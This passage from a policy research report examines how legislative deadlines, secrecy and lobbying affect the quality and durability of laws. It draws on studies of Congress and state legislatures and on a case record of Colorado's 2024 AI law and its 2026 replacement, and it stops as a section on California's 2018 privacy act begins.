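However, these studies don't test the effect of deadlines, because none of them recorded when a law's final wording first appeared. A state bill introduced in January and passed on the last night of May would count as slow, even if negotiators rewrote it that afternoon, while a bill passed in ten days in February would count as fast.

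### Who held power when a law passed

Political conditions when a law passes also affect how long it lasts. As Brenner and Fazekas summarize, Maltzman and Shipan's 2008 research on American laws suggests that a unified government writes more coherent laws and leaves agencies more freedom to adapt them, so Congress has less need to amend them. Jordan Ragusa later found that this advantage reverses after some years, and that laws passed under unified government are more likely to change in the long run.

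This can be true even though Lewallen found that unified control brings more drafting errors. A single party in charge may work fast and make more clerical mistakes, yet produce a law with fewer internal compromises for a later Congress to reopen. Corrected prints and durability measure different things, so studies that each used only one of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same law.

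Hungarian political scientists have studied laws that parliament amended in the same four-year term it passed them. They found 738 such laws between 1990 and 2014, and half of the changes came within about 15 months. These amendments peaked in the 2010–14 term, when the governing party had set a frantic pace. In December 2010 an opposition member complained that a third of the new legislation was correcting mistakes from three weeks before.

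The number of days a law had spent in parliament made no clear difference to how often members changed it. Longer laws were changed more often, and laws that needed a two-thirds majority were changed less often. The last result probably reflects the difficulty of amending such laws more than their quality, since even a badly written one can be fixed only if two-thirds of the chamber agrees.

The Hungarian figures count changed passages, so one later law that altered another in 34 places added 34 to the amended law's total. The researchers also left out laws without any early amendment, so their statistical results can't be used to explain why some laws avoided it. Laws also had unequal time to be amended. One passed in the first year of a term had at least three years, while one passed in the last month had almost none. This is a serious flaw for a study of deadlines because it would make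 laws passed just before the end of a term look durable. A hazard calculation avoids most of this problem.

### Amendments that everyone expected

An early amendment may be a planned correction rather than a sign of failure. New York's chapter amendments are the clearest case, because the governor and legislative leaders agree on them when the governor signs the original bill. In a hazard study, the original law would count as failing within months, even though everyone involved knew its text was provisional. Other laws direct a commission to recommend changes, or take effect late enough to give legislators another session to revise them.

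This objection is valid against a simple count of amendments, but it doesn't settle whether deadlines matter. Legislators may plan a follow-up law because negotiators ran out of time to put an agreed change into the bill, or because the governor waited for the signing window to demand a concession. Researchers have to read the follow-up law to tell which happened. If it corrects a definition that agencies couldn't apply, the original drafting was probably unfinished, but if it narrows the original law to fewer companies, the two sides were probably still bargaining over policy.

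People can do this kind of sorting fairly reliably. The Hungarian researchers had two coders read 1,000 amendments and decide whether each was cosmetic, such as a change in an agency's name. The coders agreed about 92% of the time, and only about 3% of the amendments were cosmetic. Separating corrections from changes of policy would be harder, because fixing one wrong word can reverse what a law requires. Records from the time would help, since a governor's signing statement, a sponsor's letter or a bill analysis may describe the problem before anyone has voted on a correction.

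The harm from a drafting error also depends on whether legislators fix it before the law takes effect. If they do, the harm is mostly wasted preparation by companies and agencies. Otherwise, people may already have obeyed the wrong rule or paid penalties under it. Legislatures have amended some state technology laws before the laws took effect, so a study that ignored the date would treat those fixes the same as fixes made after much greater harm.

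A law can also go unamended despite drafting errors. A divided legislature may leave a known defect alone because each party fears what the other would change if they reopened the law. Texas legislators hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a law they passed in 2025 will usually go unamended until 2027, even if it has serious defects. Researchers could compare states better by counting the legislative sessions since a law passed rather than the months.

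A study could avoid most of these problems by comparing laws from a single session, because they all face the same later majorities and the same chances for repair. For each law, it would record when the final wording first appeared, how long and how contested the bill was, and whether each later change was a correction, a promised revision or a new policy. Comparing only the corrections would then come close to measuring the effect of haste separately from the tendency of hard bills to pass late for other reasons.

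## Studies of lobbyists and of who knows what is in a late bill

A law without drafting errors can still contain an exemption that only one company's lobbyist asked for. Deadlines might make such exemptions more likely, but they might also shift influence from lobbyists to legislative leaders.

### How a deadline could help lobbyists

A group can defeat a bill without a majority by stalling it past a legislative deadline. Without the deadline, the bill's supporters could try again the following week. Suppose a bill must pass five choke points, and at each one its opponents have a 15% chance of stalling it until the deadline passes. The bill then has a 44% chance of surviving all five.

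Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, told Governing that people who lack the votes to defeat a bill can still "hold it hostage". Alex Garlick likewise thinks last-minute lawmaking favors whoever is delaying. Both are expert judgments rather than research findings.

Legislators who are short of time may also rely on lobbyists for text and advice. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists supply labor to legislators who already agree with them. A legislator has to work to influence a bill, has little time and staff, and cares about several bills at once. A lobbyist who provides research, political intelligence and other help lets that legislator do more on the bill they both support, without changing what the legislator wants. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies, which makes little sense if they are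 trying to buy votes or change minds.

If this theory is right, a lobbyist's help should matter more as a deadline approaches. A legislator might have 40 hours for a bill in March but only five in the session's last week. Ten hours of a lobbyist's help would then increase the total work on the bill by a quarter in March but triple it in the last week, when the legislator also has the least time to check what the lobbyist has done. Lobbyists on the other side can help their allies in the same way, so the advantage goes to whichever side has more labor to give. On a technology bill, that will often be the companies.

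The last version of a bill may reach only a few people. A lobbyist whom the negotiators consult can ask for a clause that nobody else has time to find. According to Governing, most Louisiana legislators saw the final details of the state budget only 20 minutes before their 2023 session ended.

### How it could help leaders, or the bill itself

Secrecy shuts out lobbyists too, because they can't object to a clause they haven't seen. The leaders who control the text and the calendar may gain the most from it. Garlick also told Governing that leaders can put off difficult votes until the end, which adds to the pressure on members and leaves them too little time to organize against a bill. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks some of the rush is staged. In his view, voters dislike compromise, so leaders drag out negotiations until a compromise looks unavoidable.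 These are again expert judgments. If Zelizer is right, some late bills hold few surprises for the people who negotiated them.

Rushing a bill can also help it pass despite opposition. When New York's legislature passed its gun law in about a day in 2013, nobody had much time to lobby against it. Opponents of California's 72-hour rule feared that public notice would take this advantage away.

A deadline could have all these effects on different bills, or even on the same bill. A company might spend months using delay to weaken a bill, then lose control of it on the last night, when leaders write the final version without consulting anyone.

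### Short notice in the US House

The most detailed evidence on who knows what is in a bill comes from Congress. For the dissertation *Information Control*, Curry (2011) interviewed 30 members of Congress and congressional staff and analyzed 275 important House bills from 2001 to 2008. Curry argues that party leaders and committee chairs gain power by controlling information, because other members lack the time and staff to study most bills themselves. The dissertation was the basis for a 2015 book, *Legislating in the Dark*.

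According to the interviews, committee staff often let members' aides read a draft bill only in the committee's office, usually the day before the committee meets to amend it. Each copy carries the name of a member's office, so the staff can tell who took a missing one. One aide described preparing an amendment to a science committee bill after an oil spill. The committee's rules called for the text 48 hours before the meeting and required amendments 24 hours before, but the committee released the text only 15 hours before, after the amendment deadline. The aide submitted the amendment within two hours, but the committee's staff objected that they didn't have enough time to work through it.

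A former leadership aide told Curry that people tend to put things off anyway, but that leaders benefit from waiting because members are then "more likely to go along with it." Leaders can also rush members without a closing date. In January 2007, the new Democratic majority rushed a series of priority bills through in its first ten days. The general ideas came from the party's election campaign, but few people outside the leadership had time to study the details.

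Curry measured notice as the time between a committee's report on a bill and the start of floor debate. House rules set a three-day minimum, but leaders frequently waived it. In 2008, debate on a 100-page bill on energy taxes began two minutes after the committee's report. The average time was 127 hours for bills on subjects the Speaker had made a priority and 228 hours for other bills.

Curry also estimated how much lobbying each bill might attract, by adding up what industries interested in its subjects spent on lobbying that year.

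| House bills, 2001 to 2008 | Average notice before debate |
|---|---|
| The quarter with the most potential lobbying | 102 hours |
| All other bills | 255 hours |

The difference remained after Curry controlled for the Speaker's priorities, how close the vote was and other factors. Curry's explanation is that leaders hurry these bills to keep them away from lobbyists who might turn members against them. This is the best evidence that lateness can work against lobbyists.

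Curry's study has two weaknesses. First, it measured potential lobbying by subject, so a bill that covers many subjects scores high even if nobody lobbied on it, and large packages may move quickly for other reasons, such as leaders having just finished negotiating them. Second, the data show what leaders did, not whether it worked. An aide to the minority party's leaders told Curry that when a last-minute bill matters to business, members will already be hearing from the Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. In that case, short notice hurts ordinary members more than well-connected lobbyists.

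Leaders can also make a bill hard to understand. Bills on the Speaker's priority subjects were about one and a half times as long as others, although this difference was no longer clear after Curry controlled for other factors. They also covered about one more subject area each, and that difference remained clear with those controls.

The book also examines how members voted. In a review for Washington Monthly, the political scientist Lee Drutman reports that short notice, complexity, and last-minute changes made through the rules for debate were each linked to more partisan votes. The link was most consistent for complexity. Curry interprets this to mean that members who can't study a bill follow their party. But leaders may also rush bills they expect the other party to fight, and those votes would have divided the parties anyway.

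Drutman complains that the book largely ignores what members learn from lobbyists. As a Senate aide during the debate over the 2010 Dodd-Frank law on financial regulation, Drutman relied on a detailed summary by a law firm that represented banks, because the committee's own summary was much thinner. Lobbyists also often help leaders and committee staff write bills and then win votes for them. Secrecy may therefore shift influence among lobbyists, toward those whom leaders consult.

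State legislatures may differ from Congress because their leaders often have few staff. Curry's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* reports that House leadership offices had almost nine times as many staff in 2009 as in 1979, while the typical member had one fewer aide in Washington. A leader with a large staff can keep lobbyists out and still finish a bill, but leaders in a small state legislature may need a lobbyist's help to finish one.

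### Committee reports and first drafts

Later work on Congress tested whether members who know less are more loyal to their party. Ban (2023), in *Information and Party Influence in the U.S. Congress*, used the length of 7,463 House committee reports from 1995 to 2020 to measure how much the committee told other members about a bill. When a report was 25% longer, members proposed about 4% more amendments on the floor, and support for the bill within the majority party was about one percentage point lower.

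Both effects are in the direction Curry's theory predicts, but they are tiny. The average bill received only 0.65 amendments, and about 90% of the majority party voted for it. Ban calls the evidence descriptive. Ban controlled for a bill's subject and committee, but a bill's complexity may still explain both a longer report and more amendments. The study also leaves out bills without a committee report, which made up at least half of the bills that reached a recorded vote. Some of the excluded bills had probably skipped the committee stage in a hurry, and a lack of information should matter most for these rushed bills.

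People outside Congress draft a large share of federal bills even when there is no rush. In *The Origins of Legislation* (*Notre Dame Law Review*, 2015), Sitaraman identifies eleven ways a draft can begin, including one in which a government agency and an industry agree on a text and hand it to Congress for quick passage. Sitaraman cites a survey in which congressional staff attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and another 25% to the White House and agencies.

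These are the staff's impressions, and "policy experts" covers more than lobbyists. The impressions also concern first drafts, so they don't show who wrote the clauses that negotiators added at the end. But they do make it harder to blame deadlines for outside drafting in general. A deadline limits how many people can check an outsider's text. Negotiators who settle a bill on the last night can't publish a draft and invite comments from everyone affected, as Sitaraman notes some committees do before introducing a bill.

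### Lobbying and the survival of state bills

Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require interest groups to report the bills they lobby on and the position they take, while most states don't record lobbyists' positions. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) compares these reports with what happened to each bill. Lobbying predicted a bill's fate, especially when groups lobbied against it. It strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda, but didn't appear to win votes on the committees that handled them.

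This fits the idea that opponents win through delay, since a lobbyist who keeps a bill off the schedule doesn't have to change anyone's vote. But the result could also arise because groups oppose bills that were already in trouble.

Opponents of a bill sometimes try to change it instead of killing it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a group that opposes a bill in its current form offers a legislator money or information in support of a modified version. A sponsor with one day left to move the bill may find such an offer hard to refuse. The bill would then count as a survivor in a study of which bills pass, even if the change had removed most of its effect.

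Experiments cast some doubt on how far legislators rely on lobbyists' advice. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, one of them in the South. In each of four experiments, the researchers randomly chose which legislators the lobbyist would brief on a bill or budget item, then checked whether those legislators publicly supported it. In the Southern state, a legislative staff member gave the same briefings to a separate group of legislators.

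| Experiment | Sign of support | No briefing | Lobbyist's information | Staff member's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Cosponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Northern state, 2016 | Tweeting for an education program | 2.9% | 1.4% | not tested |
| Northern state, 2017 | Tweeting for an education program | 3.4% | 2.4% | not tested |
| Northern state, 2018 | Tweeting for student aid | 0% | 0% | not tested |

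The lobbyists' information had no clear effect in any experiment. The staff member's briefings increased support by about four percentage points after Camp and colleagues adjusted for differences between the bills. Legislators apparently found the same facts more convincing when they came from someone who wasn't lobbying them.

These results are weaker evidence against Hall and Deardorff's theory than they seem, because the theory is that lobbyists help their allies do more, not that they change the minds of legislators picked at random. The Northern experiments also left out party leaders, who do much of the bargaining at the end of a session, and none of the four tested whether legislators accept a lobbyist's wording when they have no time to write their own. Personal contact may matter more than a fact sheet. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which lobbying a legislator's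 aide changed the legislator's position only if the lobbyist took the aide to dinner.

### Whether influence changes with the date

None of the studies cited here measures whether lobbyists have more influence near the end of a session than at the beginning. The closest is a 1998 study by Thomas Stratmann, which Hall and Deardorff describe, but it covers campaign money and the dates of votes, not lobbying and deadlines. Stratmann found that farm groups timed contributions around important votes on federal farm bills, giving some shortly before and some selectively afterward. According to the estimates, the groups bought votes with contribution increases of only $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff doubt that members of Congress would sell their votes for so little.

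Curry's data allow a rough comparison between the two years of a Congress. After a committee had finished with a bill, the bill was about 23% more likely to reach the floor at any given moment in the second year, when unfinished bills are closer to expiring, than in the first. That means slightly shorter notice, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance, and it doesn't show whether lobbyists gained or lost.

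Researchers could learn more from the reports from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin by adding the date of each step in a bill's progress. If delay gives opponents their power, their opposition should reduce a bill's chances most in the weeks before a deadline. Researchers could also check whether clauses from the final week match lobbyists' written proposals more often than earlier clauses do, to test whether legislators rely more on outside text when they are rushed. If secrecy mainly helps leaders, fewer late changes should come from groups outside their negotiations. Obtaining the proposals would be the hardest part, because lobbyists often send them privately.

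### Technology companies' lobbying in the states

Technology companies have increased their lobbying as states have taken up AI bills. California's legislature considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the session that began in December 2024. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives these figures for lobbying there:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
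|---|---|---|
| Meta | less than in 2025 | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | $10 million | more than $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | none reported | more than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | nearly $140,000 | more than $155,000 |

Meta's total was its highest since it began lobbying the state in 2010. Google's total fell from a year when it was fighting both AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. CalMatters also reports that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, but most of that wasn't lobbying. The $39 million includes campaign contributions, donations to nonprofits at officials' request, and a single $20 million transfer from Meta to its own political committee.

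Limited evidence suggests that lobbying was heaviest late in the year. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, reported that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025. Meta and Google spent at least $8.1 million over the whole year. If the two counts are comparable, more than two-thirds of Meta and Google's spending came in the second half, which included the end of the session and the governor's signing window. But the first figure is a minimum, and the two counts may not cover the same spending. Even if spending did rise, that would not show when the lobbying succeeded.

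Wu considers the defeat of bills on data centers' energy use one of the industry's biggest wins of 2025. Blocking the bills at one deadline gave the companies a year before legislators took up the subject again. On August 28, 2026, three days before the session was scheduled to end, *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) described legislators racing to regulate data centers while business groups tried to hold them off.

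In New York, lobbying can continue long after the legislature has voted on a bill, until the governor acts on it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported on December 3 that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, which concerns large AI developers and was still awaiting the governor's decision. A study that counted lobbying only until adjournment would miss this period.

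State lobbying is still small next to federal lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The four companies in the California table spent about $8.5 million in that state, though the federal figure covers many more clients.

Companies are also trying to influence who gets elected. Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in California's 2026 legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that such spending also worries legislators it hasn't targeted, because it might be used against them in a future election. A legislator with that worry might never introduce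 an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in any study of what happens at the deadline.

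## Case record: Colorado's AI law, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026. The state never enforced it. Legislators had passed it on the last day of the session, and that deadline seems to have contributed to the law's failure more by leaving a political dispute unsettled than by causing drafting errors.

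### How the 2024 law passed

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before adjournment. The bill was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The term means unlawful unequal treatment or impact from the use of an AI system. The bill placed duties on developers, which make AI systems, and deployers, which use them.

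Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut state senator on identical bills that other states could copy, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). On April 24 a Senate committee replaced the entire Colorado bill with the text in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which covered any AI system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. Legislators narrowed this central definition in the last two weeks of the session. Under the final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the use of the system has to result in unlawful treatment or impact.

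The Colorado General Assembly's official bill history, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists nine adopted amendments. Legislators adopted eight of them in the last seven days.

The Senate passed the bill on May 3, which left the House five days. A House committee took it up the next evening, a Saturday, and finished in under two hours. Only one of the 17 witnesses supported the bill as written, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). Eleven wanted amendments, four opposed the bill, and one, from the attorney general's department, was neutral. The opponents included the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the state's main labor federation. The committee then adopted two amendments, spending less than four minutes on each. On May 8, the last day of the session, the House amended the bill again and passed it, and the Senate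 accepted the changes.

Just before those votes, Connecticut's governor had threatened to veto that state's bill. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was also uneasy, and his administration had asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Colorado doesn't carry unfinished bills over, so Rodriguez had to pass the bill alone or start again in January. He told the Senate that the bill was "scary policy because we are in scary times with technology", and that he had already given up a much broader one.

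Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes before February 1, 2026, when the duties would begin. Some industry groups had urged a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The attorney general's office, however, had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. In June, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser publicly committed to revising the law before it took effect.

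### A failed revision and a new start date

Rodriguez introduced the promised revision, Senate Bill 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. It had one hearing, on May 5. He began by handing out an amendment that replaced the bill's text, and less than an hour later he moved to kill the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The committee approved his motion five to two. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that technology companies, consumer advocates and legislators had failed to agree on the changes.

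The same day, a group of Colorado politicians including US Senator Michael Bennet asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, according to Kiowa County Press (2025). They argued in a letter that "more time is needed", the National Law Review reported. The legislature adjourned two days later without changing the law.

At the hearing, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver chamber opposed a bill that Rodriguez had written partly to meet companies' complaints. Bargaining theory suggests they may have hoped for better terms. If the bill failed, the 2024 law would still take effect in February, but a special session or the next regular session might offer those terms first. The hearing summary doesn't record the groups' reasons, and they may simply have thought the bill would do too little.

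They got a second chance that August, when the legislature met in special session. Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25B-004, which began as another full rewrite, according to a hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) shows that a committee voted three to two against a bill to repeal the 2024 law outright. A House bill would have narrowed the law and delayed it until August 2027, but its sponsor asked a committee to drop the bill.

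In the end, Rodriguez's bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), only moved the AI law's start date to June 30, 2026, but it kept a title about measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems". Polis signed it on August 28.

The delay from February 1 to June 30, 2026 gave opponents of the law almost five extra months. MultiState had noted in 2024 that the original date allowed two legislative sessions for changes, but the second would have been only 18 days old on that date. The new date fell nearly seven weeks after that session ended, so legislators could use all of it.

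### The 2026 replacement

Polis convened a working group of businesses, advocates and others to draft a replacement. Supporters later testified that the work had taken six months and hundreds of hours, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Rodriguez introduced the result, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026, 12 days before adjournment. Legislative staff labeled their cost estimate preliminary "due to time constraints" (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026).

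The new bill spent even less time in the legislature than the 2024 bill. The dates and votes below come from the two bills' official histories, the second of which is the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 10, 2024 | May 1, 2026 |
| Senate vote | May 3, 23 to 11 | May 7, 34 to 1 |
| House vote | May 8, 41 to 22 | May 9, 57 to 6 |
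| Final Senate vote | May 8, 28 to 7 | May 12, 34 to 1 |
| Days from introduction to final vote | 28 | 11 |
| Signed | May 17, 2024 | May 14, 2026 |

Witnesses were also much more supportive. At the Senate hearing on May 5, 12 of the 23 witnesses supported the bill, 10 wanted amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The supporters included the technology association that had fought the 2025 revision, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and a disability rights coalition. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several labor groups were among those that wanted amendments.

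Most of the 2026 law's text was finished before legislators saw it, and its central definition is word for word the same in the introduced and signed versions. In 2024, legislators were still rewriting the central definition during the session's last two weeks. A study that classed laws by the date of their final vote would miss this difference, because it would count both as late.

One important clause in the 2026 law, its general start date, came late. The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gave developers until January 1, 2027, but deployers' duty to notify consumers would probably have begun as soon as Polis signed the bill. Legislators amended it between May 5 and May 8, and under the signed version of *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a few exceptions.

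That added clause seems to contain a numbering error. The exceptions are mostly provisions that the attorney general needed early to write rules, but one of them, subsection 1706(6), is about adding parties to a lawsuit, which nobody needed early. The drafters probably meant subsection 1706(5), which contains the attorney general's general power to make rules.

Read literally, the clause also postpones the repeal of the 2024 law until January 1, 2027. If so, the old law's duties formally began on June 30, 2026 and will last six months. The delay may have been deliberate, because a court order had already blocked enforcement. Neither point appears to have caused trouble so far, and commentators don't seem to have raised either.

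These look like mistakes made in haste, but the older text has flaws too. It requires review by "a individual". It also defines "materially influence" as something a system's output does, but another definition uses the phrase for something a decision does. A few errors in one law can't show whether clauses added late are worse in general.

### What the two laws require

Both laws cover important decisions about people in areas such as education, employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The 2024 law required companies to work to prevent discrimination. The 2026 law mainly requires them to tell people about automated decisions and gives people ways to challenge the results.

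| Provision | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make a decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those whose output "materially influences" a decision |
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination | None, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessments | Expected of deployers, with a risk management program and annual reviews | None |
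| Information from developers | Documents for deployers' assessments and a public summary of systems | Documents on intended uses, training data and known limits |
| Notice to consumers | Individual notice of a decision involving a covered system | Notice before the decision, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After an adverse decision | Correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review "if technically feasible" | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
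| Reports of discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation, until 2030 |
| Start date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Under the 2024 law, a deployer that completed impact assessments and met the law's other conditions gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the state could try to rebut. The law didn't strictly require the assessments, but most companies would probably have treated all these conditions as requirements.

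It is harder to tell whether the change to appeals makes the law stricter or weaker. "Commercially reasonable" lets a company argue that a review would cost too much, even when it is technically possible. But the new law defines the review more strictly. The reviewer needs training, access to relevant evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and can't simply defer to the system.

Companies also gained exemptions. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists accommodations for health providers, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices that the old law lacked or had developed less fully. But some companies may dislike the new law's rules for discrimination cases, which require courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer and prevent either from using a contract to make the other pay for its own discriminatory acts.

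### Drafting complaints and disagreements over aims

The best-documented complaint about the 2024 law's drafting was that two of its main terms were unclear. A state task force found that "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor" needed clarification, according to an August letter from TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that wanted the law paused. These terms determined which systems the law covered, so a company that misread them could have unknowingly broken the law.

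Technology companies also objected to the definition of "developer". The May 2 floor amendment (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) applied the term to anyone who develops "an artificial intelligence system", not just a high-risk one. This loose drafting probably mattered little, because the main duties applied only to developers of high-risk systems.

Other objections were to the law's aims. Technology companies told The Colorado Sun that its disclosure rules would place an undue burden on small businesses. Polis's signing letter listed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination among his reservations, according to JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. Clearer wording wouldn't have resolved either objection. A week after Polis signed the bill, lenders and other businesses told him that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain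 unaddressed", in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). They said they had offered their expertise while the legislature was considering the bill, which suggests that legislators had heard at least some of the objections and passed it anyway.

Consumer and civil rights groups supported the broad wording. Consumer Reports and its allies urged legislators to keep notices, impact assessments, and the broad definition of covered systems, because breadth makes the law harder to evade. In slides for the state task force, a public interest coalition opposed replacing "substantial factor" with a narrower term such as "controlling factor".

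A landlord might reject a tenant after looking at a software score and two references. The score could be a substantial factor without being the controlling one, so the choice between "substantial" and "controlling" could decide whether the tenant has any rights under the law. Even the most technical complaint was therefore partly about how many decisions to regulate. None of the main complaints concerned a clerical error, such as a wrong date or cross-reference.

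### What the attorney general has to settle

The 2026 law replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence". Under the new term, a system's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in a decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people.

If software ranks 200 job applicants and a manager interviews only the top 20, the ranking almost certainly counts. The answer is less clear if the manager picks 20 people by reading their résumés, then swaps one after looking at the ranking. The legislature allowed, but did not require, the attorney general to settle such cases with rules, including examples and presumptions. The attorney general must write rules by January 1, 2027 on explaining adverse decisions and on correction and human review. The legislature provided $46,190 for all this work, enough for less than half of one full-time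 position.

The argument over "substantial factor" has continued under different wording. In August 2026 the attorney general's department published draft rules that offered both a low and a high threshold for a non-trivial factor, as 葉 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A revised draft in October included a presumption about when a system has material influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the presumption should be narrower. On the consumer side, the privacy group EPIC and two allied organizations called for stronger rules.

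The rules are due on the same day companies' duties begin. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of those duties. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The legislature could have avoided the overlap by setting the deadline for the rules several months earlier.

### xAI's lawsuit

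In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 law. The federal government intervened on the company's side, about four months after a presidential executive order against state AI laws. On April 27 a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Rodriguez introduced the replacement bill four days later.

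The new law didn't end the case. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that the suit could still delay the new start date. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement remained suspended and the litigation was continuing. The suit challenges the old law, and it isn't clear how far the suspension would protect companies from the new one. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the new law to start on January 1, 2027.

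### Why the legislature replaced the law

Late drafting explains only a small part of the repeal. Legislators removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, which are changes of policy. If unclear wording had been the main problem, they could have kept the law's duties and rewritten its definitions. The change closest to a correction replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", and legislators left the hardest part of that change to the attorney general.

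The deadline may have mattered more for its effect on bargaining. On May 8, 2024, Rodriguez had the votes in both chambers but no agreement with the governor on how far the law should go. With a few more weeks, they might have settled on a narrower law that lasted. But they had another year before the 2025 session ended and still didn't reach an agreement, so time alone wasn't enough.

Industry pressure explains why the law stayed in dispute and why the replacement is narrower. Companies objected before the law passed and kept objecting until 2026. They could also act quickly. Amazon had a lobbyist registered to seek amendments to the 2025 revision one day after Rodriguez introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). But the companies couldn't get the law repealed in August 2025, and the ACLU and disability groups wouldn't have supported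 the 2026 bill if it had given them nothing. The bill kept notices, explanations, corrections and human review.

Federal pressure came too late to have started the rewrite. State leaders promised changes in June 2024, and Rodriguez had proposed two revisions before the executive order of December 2025. But the pressure could still have affected the final terms. Once the court had blocked enforcement, consumer groups had less to lose by giving up the 2024 law and companies had less to fear if talks failed, which favored a narrower bill. Repeal did not end federal objections, if legislators had hoped it would. A federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

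The law's late start date made it easy to repeal. No company had yet had to comply, so none had spent money on a working compliance program that it might want to protect, and no consumer had won an appeal under the law. Supporters therefore had no results to cite against opponents' predictions of its costs. But Polis praised the long delay when he signed the bill, and he might have vetoed it if the start date had been earlier.

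Most likely, the governor and the sponsor postponed their disagreement in 2024, and industry pressure then shaped how they resolved it. How much federal pressure mattered is the least certain part of this account, but researchers could test it by reading the original text of the August 2025 bill, which began as a full rewrite months before the executive order and the lawsuit. If that text had already dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments, federal pressure probably added little. If it had kept them, the events of the following winter and spring would have mattered more.

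## Case record: the California privacy act passed in one week

California's legislature wrote and passed a major privacy law in seven days because of a deadline for the November ballot. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets people find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. It passed even faster than Colorado's AI law, and its text had more obvious errors, but it is still in force.

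### A deadline legislators couldn't move

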